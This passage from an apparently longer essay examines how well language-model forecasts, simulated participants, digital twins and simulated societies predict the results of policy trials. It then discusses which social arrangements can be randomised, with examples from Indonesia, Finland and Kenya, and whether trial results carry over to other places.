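Vivalt also compared the models with forecasts made by averaging older trials of the same kind of programme. These forecasts had a median error of 0.093 SD, but the older trials tended to find larger effects, which are harder to forecast closely. Once Vivalt rescaled them to match the new papers, Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

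### Simulating the participants

Simulating participants has worked well for predicting the results of survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions about it. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans under each condition. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when the model's training data ended. The simulations were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges.

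However, the simulations systematically exaggerated the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because forecasts that doubled every true effect would still have a correlation of 1. Such forecasts would be useful for ranking messages, but not for deciding whether a benefit was worth its cost. The correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large trials that test many interventions at once.

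Survey experiments suit this method because a simulated participant can read exactly what the real one read and answer immediately. But policy trials usually measure what people do weeks or months later. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested simulated participants on two such trials, both of which had used official records to check who got a COVID-19 vaccine. In rural Ghana, villages saw videos with a health message, an offer of about $3 or about $10 for getting vaccinated, or neither. In Sweden, 8,286 adults got a payment of about $24, one of several nudges, or nothing.

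Without data from the trial itself, the simulated vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. Training four models on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys corrected the worst of these errors, but the estimated effects were still erratic. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the people Batistoni and colleagues had set aside for testing. The four models' estimates were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

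Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The simulated vaccination rates were now mostly within sampling error of the real ones. But the models' forecasts of the effects reproduced the pilot's results, including errors due to chance. The payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models forecast between 1.6 and 2.8. In Ghana, the models had largely memorised which villages had high vaccination rates, which didn't help with villages outside the pilot. Forecasting no effect for any intervention was about as accurate as using the models.

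These trials are too noisy to rank forecasts of similar accuracy. In Ghana, chance variation between villages could put even a perfect forecaster about 14 points off. The models had learned who gets vaccinated but not how a payment changes that. The stronger evidence for this is that their errors followed the pilot's errors, and that ordinary regressions fitted to the same data did at least as well in nearly every comparison.

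### Why both kinds of result can be right

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A simulated treatment effect is the difference between two simulated rates, so

simulated effect = true effect + (error in the rate with the policy − error in the rate without it)

A model that predicted both Swedish rates 30 percentage points too low would still get the payment's effect exactly right. The errors cancel only if they are the same in both groups, and in Batistoni and colleagues' simulations they were not. For three of the four models trained on related studies, the wording of the intervention explained 61–72% of the variation in predictions but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. A model that forecasts the effect directly doesn't need to predict the two rates correctly.

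The studies also differ in how accurate a forecast must be to be useful. Across dozens of trials on different subjects, a forecaster can score well by telling strong interventions from weak ones. In Sweden, four of the five interventions changed vaccination rates by about 2 percentage points or less, and forecasting no effect gave a typical error of 2.3 points. Vivalt's median error of 0.053 SD would be up to 2.7 points on a yes-or-no outcome, so accuracy that beats the benchmark across many trials could be useless for choosing among the Swedish nudges. This may also be why models without earlier trial data could not pick the most effective messages in the prescription-message trials.

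The studies also used different models. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and four open models small enough to retrain with little compute. They did not test frontier models, which might simulate the Swedes and Ghanaians much better. Vivalt found that newer models tended to forecast better, though most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and its successors, and the later models performed similarly.

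Better instructions can also improve simulations. *General Social Agents* gives the example of a game in which one player divides $20 with another. Telling a simulated player to offer between $6 and $9 might reproduce the human offers perfectly, but that instruction would make no sense in a $5 game. "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both. Agents with instructions tested across games in this way then predicted human play in 1,500 new games. On average, they assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as agents without such instructions did. All of these games were variations on one design, so predicting them is a much narrower task than forecasting how a benefit reform would work, but the test did use truly new cases.

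### Twins drawn from tax records

The term "digital twin" often means a language model that imitates a particular person. One public dataset contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted the answers held back for testing with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) warns that companies and universities are adopting such twins faster than anyone is validating them.

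*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for something quite different. It studies American job-training programmes that have already enrolled people, and takes the participants' later earnings from tax records. It then uses machine learning to predict what the same people would have earned without the training, based on their work histories, demographics and addresses. Only one side of the comparison is a prediction, so there is less room for error.

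Chetty's lecture *Policies to Increase Economic Mobility* (2026) describes a simpler version. It compares each trainee's earnings with the average earnings of similar non-participants, who take the place of a control group. These are drawn from 170 million working-age adults and match the trainee on age, sex, race and state, with almost the same earnings in each of the previous three years. For programmes in 13 cities, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with those from randomised trials.

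This is surprising, because the method's design doesn't guarantee that it removes selection bias. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found that methods of this sort failed to reproduce the results of a job-training experiment, which helped persuade economists that they needed trials. Chetty attributes the improvement to combining more data with finer matching. Exact matching in the full records was typically off by about $1,300 in annual earnings, while the older statistical model was off by more than $3,500 whether it used 16,000 people or 9 million.

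Chetty and colleagues do not assume that the bias is gone. They use 37 randomised trials to measure how large it tends to be, and find that their estimates have about the same typical error as the trials themselves. The trials thus serve to check a method that can then evaluate many programmes nobody randomised. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses the method to invest in training programmes, so he has a financial reason to trust it.)

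For an AI adviser, this is probably the most useful of the forecasting methods when a programme already exists somewhere and its results appear in official records. It can't evaluate an arrangement that nobody has lived under. Tax records also don't measure life satisfaction, so in the jobseeker example the method could detect an earnings advantage for A but would miss B's advantage.

### Simulated societies

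Some researchers simulate populations whose members influence one another. The AI Economist did this with reward-maximising workers. Newer systems use language-model agents with written personalities and histories. Generative Agents, an early example, had 25 characters in a village, and the later OASIS can simulate a million.

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system as a way to test untried policies. At each step, the agents' behaviour depends on who they are and on their environment, and it changes the environment for the next step. To test a policy, the researcher pauses the simulation and splits it into two branches, only one of which gets the policy. The difference between the branches is a simulated treatment effect. In principle this could capture effects that a small trial misses, such as employers changing their hiring when every jobseeker faces strict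 duties.

Zhang and colleagues' case studies include segregation in Chicago, drug procurement, and forecasts of consumer confidence and industrial activity. The two forecasts can be checked against published figures from after the model's knowledge cutoff. But an accurate forecast validates only the branch in which nothing was changed. The branch with a change could still be wrong, just as Batistoni and colleagues' models matched vaccination rates but missed the effects. Errors can also build up, since each step starts from the behaviour simulated in the last.

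Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that governments should not rely on these systems without strict conditions. They point out that even an accurate simulation is dangerous, because a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services for them or find the most effective way to deport them. Unlike a trial, a simulation needs no cooperation from the people it models.

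Their conditions are that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or simulate without accountability. Participation means that the population helps choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, because commenting on finished results leaves the main decisions to others. Accountability means recording who made each choice, having someone other than the commissioning body validate the model, and giving affected people a formal way to contest it. Campbell had a similar worry about a board of experts with a computer.

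Luo, Arora and Guirado also argue that ordinary accuracy tests can't validate a policy simulation, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policies that weren't adopted. That claim is too strong where trials are possible, since a trial shows the average result under each policy. Vivalt used trials this way, as did Batistoni and colleagues. But the argument does hold for a reform that covers a whole country at once, where governments would most want a simulation.

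### From a good forecast to a good choice

Suppose an AI forecasts that the share of jobseekers who find work will be 6 percentage points higher under A than under B, with a typical error of 6 points. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the probability that A is better is 84%. After the first wave of the adaptive experiment, with 200 people, that probability was 80%. The experiment could therefore start from the forecast, which is more informative than the uniform prior it used.

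Forecasts can also help decide what to test. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where forecasts are uncertain and where the answer could change a decision. A policy with a modest expected effect and a small chance of an excellent one may deserve a trial more than a policy that is almost certain to be mediocre. When Vivalt ranked the effects by the top of the forecast range instead of the average forecast, between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth were different.

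Adopting a policy on a forecast alone is riskier. Vivalt's sample consists of interventions that researchers thought were worth testing, and relatively few of the reported effects were harmful. The models also seldom forecast harm. Because the accuracy figures average over all the questions, a model could score well by predicting the effects of mildly helpful policies accurately while missing harmful ones. The figures therefore give little idea of whether the models would have recognised another programme like Scared Straight, which sounded sensible but made things worse.

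The problem grows if the AI also invents the policies. Suppose it proposes 1,000 policies that all do nothing, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors of 0.12 SD. The best-looking policy would have a forecast effect of about 0.39 SD, or 19 percentage points of employment, and all of that would be error. A well-calibrated forecaster avoids this by making cautious forecasts for doubtful ideas. Vivalt's models were close to calibrated on average, but only for policies that economists chose to register. An AI searching for the highest forecast would tend to move towards unfamiliar policies, where nobody has measured the errors.

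The outcomes are also selected, because Vivalt could score a forecast only if researchers had planned to measure the outcome and then reported it in a usable form. A model will readily forecast how strict duties would affect jobseekers' friendships or their sense of being trusted, which could help trial designers notice outcomes they had overlooked. But nobody can tell whether those forecasts are accurate until a trial records those outcomes.

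## Which social arrangements can be tried out by random assignment?

A forecast can be checked against a trial only if somebody can run the trial. For a benefit rule this is usually possible, because a country has thousands of jobseekers and an employment office can apply different rules to different people. A constitution can't be tested this way within a country, because the country has only one. Almost all the trials described so far tested a programme inside a society whose other rules stayed the same. An AI asked which social arrangements are good would have to judge some of those other rules as well.

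### What a trial needs

A trial needs many similar units, a unit being the smallest thing that can have its own version of the policy. In the jobseeker trial the unit was a person, and the 6-point employment gap had a standard error of 2.2 points. Suppose that offices can't treat neighbours differently, so the researchers randomise 20 towns with 100 jobseekers in each. People in the same town share a job market, so each extra person adds less information. The standard error grows by a factor of

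√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the variation in employment that lies between towns. If ρ is only 0.02, the factor is about 1.7. The standard error rises to 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 13.5, so the same 2,000 people no longer show that A beats B. With only one town in each programme, the researchers could not separate the programme's effect from any other difference between the towns, however many people lived there.

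The units should also have little contact with one another. Suppose unit A gets a policy and unit B does not, but jobseekers in both apply for the same vacancies. Those in A may find work partly by taking jobs that those in B would have got. This effect on people who did not get the policy is called a spillover. Randomising whole towns reduces the problem but leaves fewer units. When a policy's effects spread through a whole economy, even towns are too closely connected.

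Governments need to be able to withdraw a policy that fails, but withdrawing it can also do harm. In 2008 a pilot in Omitara, a settlement in Namibia, began paying about 1,000 residents 100 Namibian dollars a month. *Namibia's Omitara* (Mureithi, 2026) retells a newspaper report in which residents describe growing hunger nearly 17 years after the payments stopped. Mureithi writes for a network that promotes basic income, and these accounts can't show whether people ended up worse off than if the payments had never begun. Still, a payment is much easier to withdraw than a currency or a system of land ownership, because people base contracts and careers on those.

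Results must also arrive while they are useful, and the conclusion can depend on when the last survey takes place. According to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), researchers have completed only about 20 randomised studies of aid programmes that lasted a decade or more. In one, Ugandans who got a one-off grant earned more than the control group for up to four years, but by the ninth year the control group had largely caught up. Twelve years after the grant, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the men who had received it were earning 22% more.

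| Arrangement | Smallest unit that can have its own version | Units in a large country | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit rule for jobseekers | Person | Many thousands | People compete for the same jobs |
| Way of choosing village projects | Village | Thousands | Villagers may take years to adapt |
| Basic income for every adult | Village or town | Thousands | People must believe that it will last |
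| Electoral system for parliament | Country | One | No comparison group |
| Constitution | Country | One | It also settles who may start and stop the experiment |

Some arrangements have a smaller version that is easier to assign at random. A country can't randomise the way it elects its parliament, but it could randomise the way it elects local councils. It would then have to judge whether voters and parties behave the same way in local and parliamentary elections.

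### Letting villages vote

Randomised trials of political institutions have gone about as far as village government. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports what Olken believed was the first experiment to assign a political process at random. It was part of an Indonesian development programme in which each village proposed two small projects a year, one from the whole village and one from its women. Villages normally chose their projects at meetings attended by about 48 people, out of an average population of 2,200. Olken randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to hold direct votes instead, and turnout in those votes averaged 79%.

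The votes hardly changed what the villages as a whole chose. Roads and bridges were chosen in 59% of the voting villages and 61% of the others. The women's projects moved to poorer parts of the village, but the types of project the women chose became closer to what village leaders wanted.

Opinions of the projects changed far more. In the voting villages, the share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food was 17 points higher. Voting itself seems to have caused this, because satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, who were the only people allowed to vote on it, and adjusting for the type and location of the project made little difference. An AI that scored the two procedures only by the projects they produced would have missed most of the benefit.

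However, each village used the new procedure only once. In two of the three provinces, villagers had listed the candidate projects before anyone knew which villages would vote. In the third they drew up the lists afterwards, and the villages expecting a vote put forward more roads, the most popular type of project. Olken expects permanent votes to lead to this kind of strategy, though his main results were similar with and without it. Powerful men could also trade favours across years. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for its neighbour's project by promising to lobby for a road for it later. Researchers cannot learn from a trial of a few months whether he kept the promise.

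Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov later ran a similar trial in 250 Afghan villages, comparing secret ballots with meetings called by village leaders. Villagers were again more satisfied with the ballots, which also reduced the leaders' influence over the choice of projects. These trials, like the lottery India uses to reserve some village leaderships for women, were possible because a higher authority could set the villages' rules, and nobody has that authority over countries.

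### A benefit that people expect to end

Even when researchers can randomise a policy, they usually have to test a temporary version. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month, whether or not they looked for work. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) compares them with 173,222 others on the same unemployment benefits. A special law made participation compulsory, so nobody could drop out. The government had planned to include people in work, but left them out because the tax authority said it could not make the necessary changes in time and ministers did not want to delay.

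The basic income roughly matched recipients' previous benefits after tax, so people without work gained little, but those who found a job kept the full basic income. For a job paying €2,000 a month, the share of pay lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 65.5% to 42.5% on average. Even so, recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days (95% interval from −2.3 to 5.4 for the difference). In the second year, the difference was 6.6 days and statistically significant. But a reform in January 2018 had cut benefits for unemployed people who did too little work or training, and it affected the control group more, so the second-year difference combines the effects of both policies.

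A time limit could bias such a trial in either direction. Some people may rush into work while they can keep the extra money, which would exaggerate the effect of a permanent scheme. Others may avoid changes that pay off slowly. A Finn who retrained for 18 months before taking a job would have had six months left to collect the basic income on top of a wage, worth at most €3,360. Under a permanent scheme, the same person could collect €67,200 on top of wages over ten years of work.

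Comparisons with other policies don't settle how much the time limit mattered in Finland. Studies of permanent earnings subsidies have mostly found larger responses, which suggests that a temporary trial understates the effect. But a temporary subsidy in Canada also had a larger effect, raising employment by 0.38% for each 1% rise in the share of pay that workers kept. That share rose by 67% in Finland, so the same response would have raised employment by about 25%, but the upper end of the Finnish first-year interval was only 11%. Verho and colleagues suggest that many of the recipients lacked the skills for jobs that paid enough to bring the full gain.

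The trial was also a weak test of unconditional support, such as programme B, because many recipients kept claiming unemployment benefits and meeting their conditions. Some did so because they would otherwise have lost supplements for their children. The trial's clearest health benefit was that recipients used 8–11% less psychotropic medication, a group of drugs that includes antidepressants. Because many recipients still had to meet conditions, *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) attributes this reduction more to higher income than to freedom from conditions.

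In *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues followed the same people until 2020. During the trial, recipients were 5.6 percentage points less likely to receive social assistance, Finland's last-resort benefit, and 1.6 points less likely to buy psychotropic drugs. The researchers conclude that these effects largely faded once the payments ended. They had expected this because recipients knew the end date. The data support their conclusion clearly for social assistance, where the gap closed almost completely, but less clearly for the drugs, where it shrank only to 1.3 points. The remaining drug gap was no longer statistically significant, but the data are too imprecise to show that it had gone.

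*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Kenya that directly tested the effect of promising long-term payments. In one group of villages, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult about $22.50 a month for 12 years. In a second group, it promised the same payments for only two years. Adults in a third group got a lump sum of about $500, and a control group got nothing. When researchers surveyed the villages just before the two-year payments ended, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount on average, but only those in the 12-year group expected much more.

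The 12-year villages had 25% more non-farm businesses than the control villages, and businesses' net revenues were slightly more than 50% higher. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage labour into self-employment. The two-year payments had smaller effects on business. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, considered the 12-year group's lead over the two-year group as important as the success of the lump sums. The statistical support for that lead is modest, since the p-values for the main differences are just under 0.15 and the usual threshold is 0.05.

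The lump sums helped businesses at least as much as the promise of 12 years of payments, although they were worth far less in total. So the promise may have helped businesses mainly by making it easier to save or borrow for a large purchase, which a lump sum pays for at once. The promise did more for mental health, perhaps because people with a lump sum had no more payments coming if their investments failed.

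During the pandemic in 2020, recipients reported less hunger, sickness and depression than people in the control villages, but they lost the extra income from their new businesses. Researchers have yet to publish later economic results for the 12-year group, whose payments run until about 2030. Banerjee and colleagues chose 12 years partly because it would feel like forever to recipients at the start. That feeling will fade as 2030 approaches, so even this trial can resemble a permanent policy only for a while.

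### When nobody can randomise

A government that plans to give everyone a policy can still randomise the order in which places get it, and compare the early places with those still waiting. It can also set aside a sample of places for a trial while it extends the policy elsewhere. *Does the Graduation Program Scale?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this second kind in the Indian state of Bihar, which was giving assets, training and coaching to 155,000 very poor households headed by women. The trial randomised 129 village councils, and consumption rose by 27–29% among the households offered the programme. In a staggered roll-out, the comparison ends once the waiting places get the policy, so long-term effects are hard to measure. People who know their turn is coming may also change their plans early.

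In a natural experiment, researchers use differences that arose from an accident of law, history or geography. They can't choose which policy changes or whom the change affects, and sometimes it affects everyone at once. Iceland once gave its workers a tax-free year, and economists still disagree about how many people it drew into work.

Researchers can also compare regions of a federal country that have different laws. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories where citizens could try social experiments without risk to the rest of the country. But states choose their own laws, often for reasons that also affect the results. Olken discusses a Swiss study by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who found that citizens were happier than foreign residents in cantons where referendums were easier to hold. The comparison with foreigners, who can't vote in most referendums,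 helps to rule out differences between cantons that affect everybody. But referendums also change policies, perhaps in ways that suit citizens better, so the study can't isolate the value of taking part.

A charter city is a new settlement with its own laws, which people join by choice. It could test a whole legal system at once, but the results would be subject to selection bias, because the people and firms that move there differ from those that stay away. It can also be hard to close. Honduras authorised such zones in 2013 and repealed the law in 2022, and the investors in one of them, Próspera, responded with a legal claim for nearly $11 billion.

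### Would a learner that relies on trials think too small?

An AI that relied only on randomised evidence could draw on many trials of text messages and training courses but none of national electoral systems. If it recommended only what had passed a trial, it would favour small, quick and reversible changes, whether or not they mattered most. For example, it might spend years adjusting what jobseekers are required to do, while the number of jobs depended mainly on interest rates and trade policy.

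An AI running policy experiments could also get stuck with a worse arrangement. Campbell wanted every step of reform to be an improvement in itself, but some reforms only work when made all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in September 1967. Testing the change one street at a time would have caused crashes, and the AI would have mistakenly concluded from them that Sweden should stay on the left.

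In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper favored piecemeal social engineering, which repairs particular institutions, over Utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society according to a plan. He did so largely because piecemeal reform makes mistakes easier to learn from. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform, so every reformer will get some things wrong. A reformer who has changed one institution has a fair chance of tracing the damage and repairing it, but one who has changed everything can't tell which change caused the damage. A Utopian reformer also needs so much power to carry out his plan that he is likely to suppress the complaints that would have shown him his mistakes. Popper added that people agree more easily on which evils to remove than on what an ideal society would look like.

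These arguments support reforms that a society can correct, including many that it can't randomise. Popper's examples included unemployment insurance and budgets designed to fight depressions, both national policies. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that the two approaches differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. An AI that followed Popper could therefore recommend a large reform if people could detect its failures and reverse it.

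New Zealand voters chose a proportional electoral system in a 1993 referendum, used it in five elections, and then voted in 2011 on whether to keep it. About 58% voted to keep it. Without a control group, voters could not know how the country would have fared under the old system, but they had lived under both systems and could have voted for a change.

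## Do results from one place hold in another?

New Zealand's voters judged an electoral system by how it had worked in their own country. Governments more often borrow policies that worked elsewhere, and an AI adviser would do so constantly, since most places have run few trials of their own. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, warns against confusing the claim that a policy works somewhere with the claim that it will work for us. A good trial can show that a policy worked where researchers tried it. Its success elsewhere depends on the other place having whatever made it work, which the trial can't show.

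Random assignment made the two groups in the jobseeker trial similar to each other, but it did not make the 2,000 participants similar to jobseekers in other towns. The 95% interval for programme A's 6-point lead in employment reflects only chance differences between the groups, not how the lead might differ in a town with fewer vacancies. Economists call this the problem of external validity, meaning whether a result found in one place, time and group holds in others.

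### What a policy needs in order to work

Cartwright, a philosopher of science, calls the other conditions that a policy needs to have its effect "support factors". In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright give the example of a house that burns down because somebody left the television on. A television left on starts a fire only when there is also something like faulty wiring and flammable material. Strict job-search duties probably work only where there are vacancies that people can get to and officials who check whether they have applied.

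The treatment effect for each person, Y(A) − Y(B), depends on which support factors she has, and a trial estimates the average effect over its participants. The average effect will be the same in another place only if the support factors there have the same net effect on average.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project that began in 1980 in Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India, and covered rural areas with about 9 million people. It provided food and health care and taught mothers how to feed their children better with what they had. Malnutrition fell quickly. World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

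The World Bank then financed a project on the same model in Bangladesh from 1995 to 2002. Mothers in the project areas learned more about nutrition, but after six years, the charity Save the Children UK found that malnutrition was as common there as in areas without the project.

Cartwright discusses two explanations. Families often used the project's food to replace the child's usual meal, which went to somebody else. And the mothers who attended the nutrition lessons often didn't decide what their children ate. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and a sizeable minority of wives lived with their mothers-in-law, who ran the women's side of the household.

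The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) supports this account, noting that the bank's planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. But it also describes failures that had nothing to do with mothers-in-law. More than two-thirds of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it, which could make a feeding project disappoint anywhere. This happened partly because the project's workers had trouble reading growth charts. When evaluators tested ten workers, none recognised a chart that showed healthy growth.

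Nobody ran an experiment to separate these explanations, and both projects chose their areas by set criteria instead of at random. So the mother-in-law effect is a plausible part of the explanation, but its size is unknown.

The case still illustrates how the description of a policy affects whether it applies elsewhere. "Teach mothers about nutrition" describes what the Indian project did, but Cartwright suggests that the principle behind its success was closer to "teach whoever buys the food, shares it out and puts the child's interests first". That principle could hold in both countries, but applying it requires knowing who those people are. Howard White, who wrote the World Bank's assessment, learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological studies. An AI that had read the same studies could have raised the problem before the project began.

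Cartwright also objects to the common advice to copy a policy only where conditions resemble those of the trial. A trial's average result can hide harm to some participants, so a government would do better to look for places where the support factors are strong, or to supply the missing ones, than to reproduce the trial's mix of conditions.

### How much effects vary

Conditional cash transfers, which pay parents whose children attend school, are among the policies whose results have held up best across countries. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of their effect on attendance. All but four are positive, but they range from −8 to +38 percentage points. Deaton and Cartwright think the policy has worked widely because parents nearly everywhere want money, most don't strongly object to schooling, and many countries have schools within reach. The policy fails where something it depends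 on is missing. Santiago Levy, who created Mexico's programme, has said that some countries that want to copy it would be requiring people to visit clinics that don't exist.

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) also found large variation in a much wider set of studies. The data cover 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, including deworming, school meals, microfinance and rural electrification.

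These are the older trials that Vivalt later compared with the AI forecasts. She took 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as unconditional cash transfers and school enrolment. For each, she left out one study at a time and predicted its result from a weighted average of the others. The median error was the 0.093 SD mentioned earlier, but the mean was 0.170 SD because some predictions were far off. For employment, those errors would be about 5 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with A's lead of 6 points over B.

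Chance accounts for part of this error, since small trials would give different results even if a policy had the same true effect everywhere. In 2019 the economist Rachael Meager analysed seven randomised trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households, in countries including Bosnia, Ethiopia and Mexico. She estimated the average effect and the true spread between sites together, and found that about 60% of the observed spread was sampling variation, so the true effects varied less than the trial results did. The average effects on household businesses and consumption were small and possibly zero. Effects were larger, but also more varied, among households that had run a business before.

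Some of the real variation is predictable. Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after she allowed for sample size. Accounting for such characteristics noticeably reduced the unexplained variation, but this is possible only when researchers report them. *Generalization in the Tropics* (Peters, Langbein and Roberts, 2017) reviewed 54 randomised trials of policies in developing countries, published in eight leading economics journals between 2009 and 2014. It found that the papers often left out information a reader would need, although 96% of them drew conclusions about people outside the trial.

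| Question about generalising | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Do the participants resemble the people who would get the policy? | 77% |
| Might the effect change in the long run? | 46% |
| What might happen if the programme grew? | 44% |
| Did the trial deliver the policy differently from how it would normally run? | 20% |

These figures are generous, because Peters and colleagues counted any mention as a discussion. A result may still hold elsewhere even if the paper doesn't discuss whether it would. But researchers or non-governmental organisations ran the programme in more than 60% of the trials, so the last question was relevant to most of them. An AI that learned from these papers would often be unable to tell whether an effect came from the policy or from unusually capable staff.

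Trials also tend to take place where success is likely. *Interpolating and Extrapolating Impact Estimates* (Labarta, Lybbert and colleagues, 2025) describes economist Hunt Allcott's study of an American energy-saving programme. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and its effect fell as it expanded to other areas. Averaging the early trials would have overstated the effect elsewhere, however many trials there were.

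### Adjusting a result for a new population

If researchers know how the people in a new place differ from those in the trial, they can reweight the result. Suppose a second jobseeker trial includes both towns and villages. A's lead over B is 10 percentage points in the towns and 2 in the villages, and 80% of the participants live in towns. The trial as a whole finds an effect of

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4 points

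A region where only 20% of jobseekers live in towns should instead expect

(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.6 points

The adjusted figure is also less certain, because it depends mainly on villagers and the trial had few of them. With 2,000 participants, 400 would be villagers, and the standard error of their 2-point effect would be about 5 points. Reweighting raises the standard error of the overall effect from about 2.2 points to 4.0. The 95% interval for the region runs from about −4 to 12 points, so A could be better or worse than the alternative there, even though it did clearly better among the trial's participants.

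This method assumes that townspeople and villagers in the new region would respond as their counterparts in the trial did. Deaton and Cartwright divide this assumption into three conditions, any of which can fail.

First, the characteristics used for the weights must include everything that changes the effect. Suppose that strict duties raise employment by 12 points among people with a bus to a large employer, and do nothing for anyone else. In the trial, five-sixths of the townspeople and one-sixth of the villagers had such a bus, so the effects were 10 points for townspeople and 2 for villagers. In the new region, where townspeople are a fifth of the population, half of them have a bus and none of the villagers do. The true effect is 0.2 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.2 points, a third of what the reweighting predicted. If nobody recorded who had a bus, the trial data would not reveal the mistake.

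The relevant characteristics must also vary within the trial. If every participant looked for work during a boom, the trial has no recession group to weight more heavily. Deaton and Cartwright give the similar example of carrying a result from a time of low inflation to one of high inflation.

Finally, the same causes must operate in both places. If the result in Bangladesh was disappointing because different people controlled the food there, reweighting the Tamil Nadu families to match Bangladeshi families by age, income and schooling would not have predicted it.

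### Theory, or more trials?

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright conclude that researchers should try to discover why policies work, not only which ones worked. They illustrate the danger of relying on past results alone with a story from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A chicken learns from experience that the farmer brings food every morning, but on Christmas he wrings her neck. A randomised trial would also have led her to expect food that day, because it would not have revealed why farmers keep chickens.

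They argue that a randomised trial loses its great advantage when somebody wants to use its result elsewhere. The trial can measure an effect without any theory of what causes the outcome, but applying the result in a new place requires knowing which causes matter and how they combine.

The RAND health insurance experiment in the United States found that medical spending fell by 0.1–0.2% for each 1% rise in the price patients paid. Policy analysts have since treated this figure almost as a universal constant. Economists later argued that recent studies do not reproduce it and that the original evidence for it may be weak.

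The same experiment also shows how theory can help. It made medical care cheaper for only a few years, so participants had a reason to bring treatment forward. The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted to know how a permanent price cut would change the care people used now. He divided the answer into two parts:

effect of a permanent cut = effect of cheaper care now on care used now + effect of cheaper care later on care used now

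The trial measured the first part but not the second, because the price went back up. But follow-up data could show how cheaper care during the trial changed the care people used afterwards. The standard theory of consumer choice implies that this change equals the missing part, after adjusting for the change in people's real income. If visits to the doctor rose by 10 per 100 people during the trial and fell by 3 afterwards, a permanent cut would raise them by about 7. An AI could apply the same reasoning to the temporary benefit trials described earlier, if the theory is true.

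That proviso is the weak point in Deaton and Cartwright's position, because a theory that explains why a policy works and also predicts well is hard to find. Under the standard theory, people should respond to a tax rise as they would to an equal pay cut. Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that people may not, and that behavioural economics has not yet supplied a general replacement. Still, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used theory to partly predict the effects of Mexico's school payments, by treating them as a cut in children's wages combined with a rise in parents' income.

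Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, two prominent defenders of trials, think that people and economies are similar enough for carefully studied cases to be informative about new ones. The best way to check this is to repeat a trial in many places. The graduation programme, which succeeded in Bihar, was tested earlier in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Its effects there were mostly positive, lasting and of similar size, except in Honduras, where the chickens given to households died. Another trial in southern India found no benefit, apparently because the control group could get much the same help from other sources.

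Deaton and Cartwright accept that these trials are important evidence that aid can help people escape poverty traps, but they deny that repeated success is enough to predict the next result. The exceptions support them. Dead chickens and rival programmes are good explanations for the two failures, but an average of the successful trials would not have predicted either one.

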